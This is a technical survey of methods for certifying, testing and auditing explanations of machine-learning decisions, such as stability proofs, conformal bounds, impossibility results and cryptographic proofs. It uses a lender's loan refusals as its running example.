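Xue and colleagues make a proof possible by altering the model. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, takes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, blanks it otherwise, and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. No class probability can therefore change by more than λ. In the worst case the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ, so if their probabilities with only the highlighted features visible are p_A and p_B, the explanation is stable up to radius

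$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, r is 3.4, so revealing any three further features cannot change the answer.

Averaging over every way of blanking n features would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. But the proof doesn't require the features to be blanked independently, so the researchers use a linked scheme with only 64 patterns. This lets them compute the average exactly, so the certificate needs no confidence level.

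Since the two probabilities can differ by at most 1, the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is four features at λ = 1/8 and one at λ = 1/2. A larger radius requires hiding more of the input, which makes the smoothed model less accurate. In the experiments, accuracy fell more for ResNet50, an older type of image network, than for Vision Transformer, whose design handles missing patches better. The certified radii are also very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none until they had revealed up to half of the image.

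A more serious objection is that the proof applies to the smoothed model, which can give different answers from the original. If the lender made its decisions with the original model but certified explanations of the smoothed one, the certificates would be about decisions it had never made. The lender could also make its decisions with the smoothed model and name that model version on the certificate. But at λ = 1/8, each copy of an application would contain only two or three of its twenty facts on average, so the smoothed model would probably be a poor judge of loans.

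### Counting how often the answer survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, leave the model as it is and weaken the claim. They define soft stability by a stability rate, which is the share of all the ways of revealing up to r further features that leave the prediction unchanged. A tester estimates it by drawing N of these additions at random and counting. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

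$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 738 draws, however many features the input has. (The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so a Clopper–Pearson bound would usually be tighter.)

The rate can distinguish explanations that a reader could not. The team's blog shows two similar-looking highlighted versions of the same photograph, one from LIME and one from SHAP. When up to two more patches were revealed, the prediction stayed the same 37% of the time for LIME and 76% for SHAP, both well below a 95% standard.

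The stability rate can be high even when a single fact would reverse the prediction. Suppose that revealing the applicant's long-held job always makes the model switch to approval, and that no addition of up to three facts that leaves out the job does. The hard-stability radius is zero, because one fact can change the answer. But the stability rate is 95% at radius 1, since 18 of the 19 possible additions (including adding nothing) leave the refusal in place. At radius 3 it is 84%. An applicant would surely want to know about the job, so a tester who finds such a fact should report it along with the rate.

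Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling test for hard stability. As in the test of a rule, 59 draws without an exception certify a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The test can only show high soft stability, because sampling cannot rule out every exception.

The experiments covered three image networks, tested on 2,000 photographs cut into 196 patches each, and the language model RoBERTa, tested on 10,653 short texts from Twitter. LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods each selected the top quarter of the features, and a randomly chosen quarter served as the baseline. On images, all four methods had higher stability rates than the baseline, with LIME and SHAP the highest. The differences were smaller on text, so a high stability rate there is weaker evidence that the method has picked out the right words. Sampling gave informative results at radii well beyond 1/(2λ), where smoothing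 certifies nothing.

They found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, generally raised the stability rate and reduced the transformer models' accuracy only slightly. In theory, smoothing takes a certain lower bound on the rate and multiplies its distance from 100% by λ, so a bound of 80% becomes 90% at λ = 0.5. The improved rate again applies to the smoothed model, so the lender could claim it only by using that model to make decisions.

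### Certifying an attribution pixel by pixel

An attribution map can also change when the image changes slightly, even if the prediction does not. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels against such changes. They add random noise to the image 100 times, compute an attribution map for each noisy copy, and mark its top K% of pixels. They certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would be in the top K% for more than 75% of noisy copies, and as unimportant if the test shows that it would be outside the top K% for more than 75%. Otherwise the method abstains.

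The label then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times 0.674\approx 0.10 ,$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required share of 75%, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The confidence level is 99.9%.

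This covers only very small changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each number can change by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The researchers also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, at which most methods had fewer certified pixels.

The smoothing applies to the attribution map, so the classifier is unchanged. The guarantee covers the smoothed map, not the one the method would normally produce from the clean image, so a user has to see the smoothed map.

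Each certificate needs 100 attribution maps. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, used 6,000 random masks for each map, so certifying one image took 600,000 runs of the model. Because this took so much computation, the researchers used only 100 images. When they raised τ to 0.95, no method had any certified pixels, because even 100 maps in complete agreement can establish a share of only 93% at this confidence level. Reaching 95% would have taken at least 135 maps.

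They tested twelve methods, both on the input pixels and on the network's final layer, where the map is coarser and has to be enlarged to fit the image. To check whether the certified pixels were in a sensible place, they arranged four photographs of different things in a square, asked for an explanation of one, and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell in that photograph's quarter. The table summarises the results for ResNet-18, a small image network.

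| Method | Certified pixels, input | Correct quarter, input | Certified pixels, final layer | Correct quarter, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Most of any method | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Second most | Yes | More than at the input | Yes |
| Occlusion (slides a mask across the image) | Few | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Gradient | Almost none | Yes | Nearly all | No better than chance |
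| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Worst of the gradient family | Nearly all | No better than chance |
| Integrated gradients; input × gradient | Almost none | Yes | More than at the input | Yes |
| Five class activation methods (CAM, Grad-CAM and relatives) | Few | Worse than chance | Many | Yes, though most fail at larger radii |

### Stable explanations that are wrong

The gradient methods gave explanations that were stable but wrong. At the final layer they produced almost the same grid-like pattern whatever the noise, so nearly every pixel passed, but the pattern had nothing to do with where the object was. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the only requirement is to minimise an explanation's sensitivity to the input, and every input gets the same explanation. For example, if the lender's software printed "high debts and a missed payment"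 on every refusal, no small change to a refused application would change the reason given unless it also changed the decision.

Stability can also conflict with the truth about the model. In the four-item points table used to illustrate proofs, an applicant with a debt ratio of 45.1% gets 3 points for it, and one with 44.9% gets none. A faithful explanation would mention the debt ratio for the first applicant but not for the second. Smoothing would blur this difference, even though it is real and both applicants would want to know about it.

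The conflict is sometimes milder, because some of the variation in an explanation is noise. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports an experiment that averaged gradient explanations of handwritten digits over wider and wider neighbourhoods. The explanations became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input. Their error as a description of the model fell and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures. It greatly increased faithfulness on measures that allow for noise in the input, but the same team had designed those measures.

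Anani and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting the pixels certified as important and measuring how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. At the input, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE, which also did best on the location test. At the final layer, it also fell steeply for the two gradient methods, even though their certified pixels were in the wrong places. The researchers suggest that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the image regardless of where the important parts are. An explanation can therefore pass a deletion test but fail the location test.

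The lender can check more directly by testing its rule's precision, and it should reject a rule that fails, however stable the explanation is. If the rule passes, the lender can use a stability test to check whether a few more facts from the applicant's own file would have changed the decision.

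## Error bars on attribution scores and coverage over many cases

Instead of a rule, the lender could print SHAP scores, such as 14 points for the debt ratio and 10 for the missed payment. Software usually estimates these scores from a random sample of feature subsets, because averaging over all of them would take too long. A second run on the same application therefore gives slightly different scores, and if the sample is small, it may rank the reasons differently. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows two LIME explanations of the same COMPAS prediction, one from 100 samples and one from 2,000, that contradict each other about which features matter.

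### An interval for each score

To take one sample for the debt ratio's score, the software picks at random which of the applicant's other facts to treat as known and fills in the rest from another applicant. It then runs the model with and without the applicant's own debt ratio and records the difference. The score is the average of these differences. Suppose that 100 samples average 14 points, with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% interval is

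$$14\pm1.96\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{100}}\approx 14\pm 3.9,$$

or 10.1 to 17.9. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. With 400 samples, the interval runs from 12.0 to 16.0.

LIME and KernelSHAP, the common version of SHAP, get their scores by fitting a linear formula to the sampled outputs. Slack and colleagues' BayesLIME and BayesSHAP make this fit a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values centred on each usual score. From a small first batch of samples, they also predict how many more a user needs for an interval of a given width. For images of the digit 4, the predicted number ranged from about 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the width.

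The 95% intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were checked by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the score computed from 10,000. Across thirteen sets of test cases, the BayesLIME intervals contained that score 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and the BayesSHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the figure for BayesSHAP was 89.6%. A lender should therefore run the same check on its own model before labeling its intervals "95%".

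### Is the top reason really the top reason?

A refusal letter usually lists a few main reasons, so their order may matter more than their exact scores. Suppose the missed payment's score is 10 ± 3.9 and the debt ratio's is 4 points higher. The standard error of the gap is 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The top score is also the most likely to be an overestimate, since sampling error may have put it on top.

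*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a test that allows for the leader having been picked because it scored highest. For each feature below the leader, the test computes the probability of a lead at least this large if the leader were not really ahead, given that it came out on top. If this probability is below α for every lower feature, the test confirms first place and moves on to second, stopping at the first failure. The confirmed part of the ranking is entirely correct with probability at least 1 − α. A second version checks only that the top few features are the right ones, which is enough for a letter that lists its reasons in no particular order.

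They also estimate how many samples a close pair needs. For the debt ratio and the missed payment, the formula gives

$$n=\Big(\frac{1.96}{14-10}\Big)^2(20^2+20^2)\approx 193$$

samples per feature. (The two 95% intervals would still overlap slightly at that point, so overlap alone does not show that the order is uncertain.) The lender can't simply keep sampling until the test passes, because every extra look is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker either use a stricter test designed for repeated looks, or throw away the samples for an undecided pair and draw new ones.

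The basic test was run on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 runs per input. The error rate never exceeded α. But on German Credit, with α at 5%, there were more than a quarter of the inputs for which the test could not confirm even the top feature, and the median number of confirmed places in the ranking was one. A lender that ranked four reasons on this evidence would often be giving them in an order the test had not confirmed.

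### Conformal prediction

A lender with thousands of letters to send might prefer a fast approximation with a known error. Suppose it trains a small model to guess the SHAP scores directly, without sampling. Conformal prediction can put a bound on the error of these guesses, whatever the small model looks like inside:

1. Choose 199 past applications at random, none of them used to train the small model.
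2. Compute careful SHAP scores for each, using a very large number of samples.
3. For each application, record the largest gap between a quick score and the careful one.
4. Sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest, say 2.5 points.
5. For each new application, state that every quick score is within 2.5 points of the careful one.

If the new application comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, so it falls in the first 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. In general, with n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the calibration error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

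The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling all the cases would not change the probabilities. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which applies the method to errors made by AI agents, notes that this holds for independent draws from one population.

The 95% coverage here is an average over both new applicants and random choices of the 199 cases. For any particular 199, the true coverage will usually be between 92% and 98%. A lender that wants to be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage should use the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th.

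### Conformal and Venn methods for explanations

The lender can calibrate its quick scores because it can also compute the careful ones, though slowly. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) points out that two earlier methods, from 2023 and 2024, also need correct explanations to calibrate against, and that such explanations may not exist for images. Its method checks whether the highlighted part of an image is enough to reproduce the model's prediction. This check requires only the model. The user sets the confidence level.

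Venn prediction, a relative of conformal prediction, produces probabilities instead of error bounds. Suppose 40 calibration applications match the lender's rule and the model refused 37 of them. When a new matching application arrives, Venn prediction calculates the group's refusal rate twice, counting the new application first as an approval and then as a refusal. The two rates are 37/41 and 38/41, so the method reports a refusal probability of 90.2% to 92.7%. *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2022) proposes using such ranges to measure the uncertainty of explanatory rules and to compare the techniques that produce them. One of its examples is a rule that predicts which telephone customers will leave, based on their calls and the length of their account.

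The range is narrow because it reflects only the unknown answer for one new case. It isn't a confidence interval for the rule's precision. A certificate of precision would need the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is about 82% for the same 37 refusals in 40.

Calibrated Explanations uses Venn–Abers calibration, which converts a model's score into a calibrated range of probabilities. The original method gave feature scores and counterfactuals with uncertainty estimates for yes-or-no predictions, and *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-Class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) extends it to more than two classes. If a lender calibrated the method on whether past borrowers defaulted, the ranges would describe the risk of default, but they would not show that the explanation matched the model's original, uncalibrated estimate.

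### What 95% coverage means for one applicant

Suppose the lender sends 10,000 letters and the error bound holds for 95% of them. It might hold for only 60% of the letters to one tenth of the applicants, perhaps the self-employed, and for about 98.9% of the rest:

| Applicants | Letters | Bound holds | Bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 400 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 8,900 (98.9%) | 100 |
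| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 500 |

The self-employed receive a tenth of the letters but four fifths of the bad ones, and the overall promise is still true. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that it could hold even if every error fell in one group.

In experiments with *CONFEX* (2025), a method that gives counterfactuals conformal guarantees, the simplest version met its overall coverage target of 90% with a neural network trained on income data. But when the researchers divided the cases into bins, coverage differed from the target by about 4 percentage points, and by 13 in a simulated test.

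A partial remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that the self-employed get a bound based on other self-employed applicants. Their bound would probably be wider, but it would hold for 95% of them. Each group needs enough data of its own, however. A tenth of 199 cases is about 20, and with so few the bound is the largest error among them. With fewer than 19, there is no valid 95% bound. Someone also has to choose the groups, and coverage could be right for the self-employed and for the under-25s but poor for self-employed people under 25. The lender can't keep dividing the groups down to a single applicant, because nobody else has exactly the same file.

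Changes in the population can also invalidate the coverage guarantee. If the self-employed grew from 10% to 30% of applicants and nothing else changed, overall coverage in the example would fall from 95% to about 87%. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for when the mix of groups changes but the distribution of cases within each group doesn't. The method gives calibration cases more weight if their group has grown, so each self-employed case would count three times as much. The lender has to know the new mix, and reweighting doesn't help if the self-employed applicants themselves have changed.

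### A narrow interval around the wrong number

More samples narrow the interval around a score, but they do not make the score an answer to the reader's question. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples the uncertainty about LIME's coefficients vanishes, while the mismatch between a straight line and a curved model remains. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that the problem is broader. They regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a model, and say it needs a clear link to a question people ask. Counterfactuals and anchors have such a link, but in their view attributions mostly do not, because "which features are important?" has been turned into many formulas that give different answers.

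The refused applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would lower the estimate. A score of +14 doesn't answer this question. If a model uses only one feature, the SHAP score is the output for this applicant minus the average output. An estimate of 38% against an average of 24% gives +14 whether lowering the debt ratio slightly from 52% would raise or lower the estimate. The score compares this applicant with others, most of whom have debt ratios far from 52%, while the applicant is asking about a small change.

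In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this to any attribution method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The result also requires the model to come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of several straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do.

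Under these conditions, any behaviour near the applicant can occur in a model with any score. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the average produces the desired score. Now consider a method that uses only the score to decide whether the estimate rises or falls with the debt ratio. By the theorem, its lowest chance of a correct answer among models where the estimate rises and its lowest chance among models where it falls add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

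That is a worst case over all models in the family, and the scores might work better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to judge which way to move a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

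They propose querying the model directly. The lender can resubmit the application with a debt ratio of 51%, 50% and so on, and see how the estimate changes. Testing many features at once takes far more queries. They calculate that about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting, with no false alarms, whether ten features together can shift a smooth model's output by more than 1% when each may change by 5%.

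### When a score does carry information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a reader must know about a model for an explanation to be useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone did not. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth. A lender could therefore make its SHAP scores more meaningful by disclosing such a limit. An explanation can meet this definition and still rule out very little.

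The same paper proves that a rule with a precision below 100% is uninformative for trees of any depth, meaning that the rule can't settle the decision for any particular person on a list. The proof starts with a list of applicants, then builds a tree that gives them any set of decisions while keeping the rule's overall precision at 95%. This doesn't undermine the lender's 95% rule, because the lender fixes the model before the tester draws applicants at random, so each matching applicant has a 95% chance of refusal.

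Other impossibility results arise when the scores must meet additional requirements. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that for some models, no attribution can both point towards a better outcome and change smoothly with the input. Suppose a lender approves small and large loans but refuses mid-sized ones. The score should point towards a smaller loan just below the middle of the refused range, and towards a larger loan just above it. A smooth score has to pass through zero in between, where it points towards neither.

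*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with features that rise and fall together, such as total debt and monthly repayments. Two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, so no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and unchanged when the lender retrains. A computer has checked the theorem's proof. The theorem matters less for a certificate that covers one named model version, because the ranking doesn't have to stay the same after retraining. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of correlated features together, which might combine total debt and monthly repayments into one reason, "your debts", and proves that group scores can work where separate scores fail.

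### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

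The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They ran the sampling methods until the scores stabilised or used far more samples than usual, so random noise was not the main cause of the disagreements they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

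In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain why explanation methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all fit a simple formula to the model, but over different sets of altered inputs and with different measures of error. They also prove that a formula that fits well over one set must fit badly over some other, unless the model is as simple as the formula. The best explanation therefore depends on the inputs it has to hold for. A certificate should specify the method and the set of altered inputs next to each interval, just as a certified rule has to specify D.

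Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, which lets the developer adjust how much the methods differ. This changes the model, and two methods can still agree on a wrong explanation. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the same standard axioms tend to give similar scores. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as a clue to how the model behaves. That could help the lender's engineers discover that two features interact, but an applicant with two conflicting lists of reasons would still not know which figure on the form to correct.

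## When the model's owner supplies the explanation

The tests and proofs described so far assume that the tester can run or read the model that made the decision. In practice, the lender keeps the model private and writes the letter explaining the decision. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank gains from giving a refused applicant an explanation that is hard to contest, because an accurate one could become evidence of discrimination in court. Researchers have already built models that discriminate while their explanations look innocent. Even without such a model, a dishonest lender could compute the explanations from a different model or switch models after an audit.

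### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) places grey-box access, which gives the auditor some internal signals but not the whole model, between black-box and white-box access. Refused applicants who pool their letters have less access than any of these three levels provides, because they see answers only for their own files.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What the lender could still hide |
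|---|---|---|
| Letters and decisions only | Compare each explanation with the decisions on other people's files | Errors in any explanation that covers almost nobody else |
| Free queries | Test a stated rule on made-up applications | Behaviour on inputs the auditor never tries |
| Weights | Search for exceptions with a solver and read the model's sensitivity to each feature | Behaviour that depends on mechanisms too complex to analyse |

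At every level, the lender could also show the auditor one model and use another for real decisions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system freely, because queries give concrete evidence about the system and don't require understanding its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a company may limit queries so tightly that the results are not statistically significant.

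### What applicants can learn by pooling their letters

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study the weakest of these positions. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases from D, each with the model's output and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple formula that should match the model there. For the lender's letter, the region is everyone who meets both conditions, and the formula is "refuse". An explanation is bad if it disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of its region, and the auditor must estimate the share of explanations that are bad.

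The difficulty depends on the locality λ, which is the smallest share of D that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, some model and set of explanations will give it at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate if the number of cases is below

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where ε is the error the auditor can tolerate and c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so when the tolerance is small, the two results nearly match.

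An explanation can be tested only on cases inside its region. If the lender's rule covers 2% of applicants, a pool of 2,950 files should contain about 59 that match, enough for the test that allows no exceptions. If the letter listed a dozen exact facts and covered one applicant in a million, the same test would need 59 million files.

Combining weak evidence from many letters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the pool contains one other applicant for each region, and a tenth of these applicants got a decision that contradicts the explanation. Every letter might be wrong about 10% of its region, or a fifth of the letters might be wrong about half of their regions and the rest perfect. With γ at 20%, no letters are bad in the first scenario and a fifth are bad in the second, but we can't distinguish the two with one comparison per region. The proof uses models for which even several cases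 from the same region reveal nothing.

Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With twenty dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to be similarly local, although they think that *Anchors* rules for tables with few columns can be audited. (Their result doesn't cover SHAP, whose scores have no obvious region.)

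A lender could therefore escape this kind of scrutiny by giving longer and more specific reasons. An honest lender's reasons could also be too long for this scrutiny to work, since the exact reasons that solvers found for German credit data averaged about twelve conditions.

An auditor who can choose the inputs avoids the bound, because 59 made-up applications inside the region are enough, however few real applicants fall there. But the auditor still has to know that the model being queried is the one used to refuse real applicants.

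### Proof that the lender used the promised model

ExpProof addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the lender computes from the model's weights and publishes. The string does not reveal the weights, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

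With each decision, the lender sends a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The lender could steer the result if it alone chose the nearby inputs for LIME, so the lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the inputs. The proof covers the model's output on each of these inputs. The lender also proves that the fitted formula is close to the best possible one, which takes less computation than repeating the fit inside the proof.

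Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features, using 300 nearby inputs per explanation. For neural networks, a server with 64 processors produced each proof in at most about 1.5 minutes. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in 0.12 seconds. One version of LIME averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so producing proofs for 10,000 letters one after another would take about eight days. A variant that first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision, and explains the model there, took 4.85 minutes per proof.

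These networks had only two layers of 16 units each. That may be enough for a loan form, but larger models would take longer. The cryptographic software also required rounded weights, which reduced accuracy by about 1%.

The proof certifies how the lender computed the explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model. If LIME approximates the model poorly near this applicant, the explanation still passes. The proof also doesn't detect a model built to make its explanations look harmless. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model.

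The same tools could support a certificate for the lender's rule. The lender would commit to its model, and the tester would then choose 59 matching applications and ask for a proof of the model's answer to each. Yadav and colleagues did not test this, but it requires fewer proved predictions than the 300 their LIME explanations need. The commitment would also be a better "model version" on the certificate than "4.2", because applicants could use it to check that the tested model had produced their refusals.

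### A helpful adviser and a hostile one

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, replace the model with a program called Arthur, which classifies each input from the explanation alone, seeing only a few of the input's features. A second program, Merlin, sees the whole input and selects features that will lead Arthur to the correct class.

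On their own, the two programs can develop a code. In the paper's example, sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island.

A third program, Morgana, prevents this by selecting features that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur's input doesn't show which program sent the features, and Arthur can answer "don't know". If Arthur relies on the code, Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat and get the answer "island". Training therefore pushes Arthur to reject ambiguous features and Merlin to send ones that distinguish the classes.

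The guarantee rests on two error rates, each taken for the class where it is worse. Let ε_c be the chance that Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's features, and ε_s the chance that Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong one. If the two classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

$$1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{k\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+k\,\varepsilon_s},\qquad k=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

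Among inputs that contain the selected features, precision here is the share that belong to the same class. For the lender, the class could be the system's own past decision. With ε_c at 5% and ε_s at 1%, the guaranteed average precision is 94% if k is 1, 85% if k is 10, and 44% if k is 100.

The first part of k, the asymmetric feature correlation κ, measures how strongly features that are spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs of the other. Suppose one class contains six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six different fish. The other class contains six pictures that each show one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Merlin can send a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for six of the seven pictures in each. Morgana can exploit this strategy only on the two pictures that show six objects.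 Yet each fruit and fish appears once in each class, so the features have a precision of 50%. In this example κ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues have no practical way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, although they conjecture that Merlin would find such misleading features hard to discover.

The second part, α, compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use the same features. If Morgana is worse at searching than Merlin, a low ε_s may only mean that Morgana missed the features that would have fooled Arthur. A lender whose letters name two of twenty facts can rule this out by having Morgana try all 190 pairs for every applicant, but an exhaustive search is impossible for images.

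The guarantee also covers only the average precision, and an average of 94% ensures only that about 70% of individual explanations have a precision above 80%.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal discrimination. They used census data, trained the system to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for naming sex as the reason. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled a person's sex through education and working hours, and the discrimination continued. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to naming sex. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to guessing. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because Merlin could use them as substitutes for sex. The method can't prevent such substitution, since these features are informative, and a person would have to recognise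 them as proxies.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. The two were close when Merlin could send many pixels, but the guarantee was far too low when Merlin could send only a few.

An auditor could bring their own Morgana and measure ε_s on test cases. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) notes that both error rates are easy to estimate this way, whereas precision is not. The auditor's Morgana would have to be as good at searching as the lender's Merlin. The lender would also have to make its decisions with Arthur, which may be less accurate than an ordinary model. The theory so far covers only two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the framework by exchanging higher-level concepts instead of pixels.

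### Two models with the same record

A lender might instead offer its model's record of high accuracy, good calibration and conformal coverage at the promised level. This isn't enough, as the example of the empty box on the loan form showed. Shakhovska and colleagues state the result as a separation theorem, which covers every quantity an auditor could compute from the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data.

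In general terms, the empty box is a feature v that is zero throughout that data, and the scores of the two models satisfy

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x).$$

Any test based on the certification data is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm for either model. We can make both the difference in sensitivities and the loss of accuracy large by choosing W (the second model's hidden weight on v) and how often v becomes active after deployment.

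In a demonstration on artificial data, both models had an accuracy of 82.4% and a coverage of 88.2%. When the hidden feature became active, the second model's accuracy fell to 41%. The similarity between its sensitivities and the clean model's was 0.19, where 1 means identical. Shakhovska and colleagues call this similarity "fidelity", but it compares two sets of feature weights, not an explanation's outputs with a model's. Even when the hidden feature varied slightly in the certification data, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point.

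The similarity score needs a trusted reference. The clean model scores 1 because its own sensitivities are the reference. If the lender had submitted the other model first, that model would have scored 1 instead, so someone still has to judge whether the original reasons are acceptable.

### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying a model only within its "competence envelope", the conditions under which both its predictions and its explanations meet a standard. In their main experiments, the model's conformal prediction sets had to contain the correct answer at least 88% of the time, and the difference between its feature weights and the reference, measured as one minus their similarity, could be at most 0.20. They trained a simple model to predict which messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine people would forward most.

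| Condition | Coverage (at least 0.88) | Change in weights (at most 0.20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January messages, 4,000 training examples | 0.95 | 0.13 | Passes |
| January messages, 300 training examples | 0.91 | 0.33 | Explanation fails |
| May messages, 4,000 training examples from January | 0.81 | 0.13 | Prediction fails |
| 70% of the weights removed to save computing power | 0.88 | 0.26 | Explanation fails |
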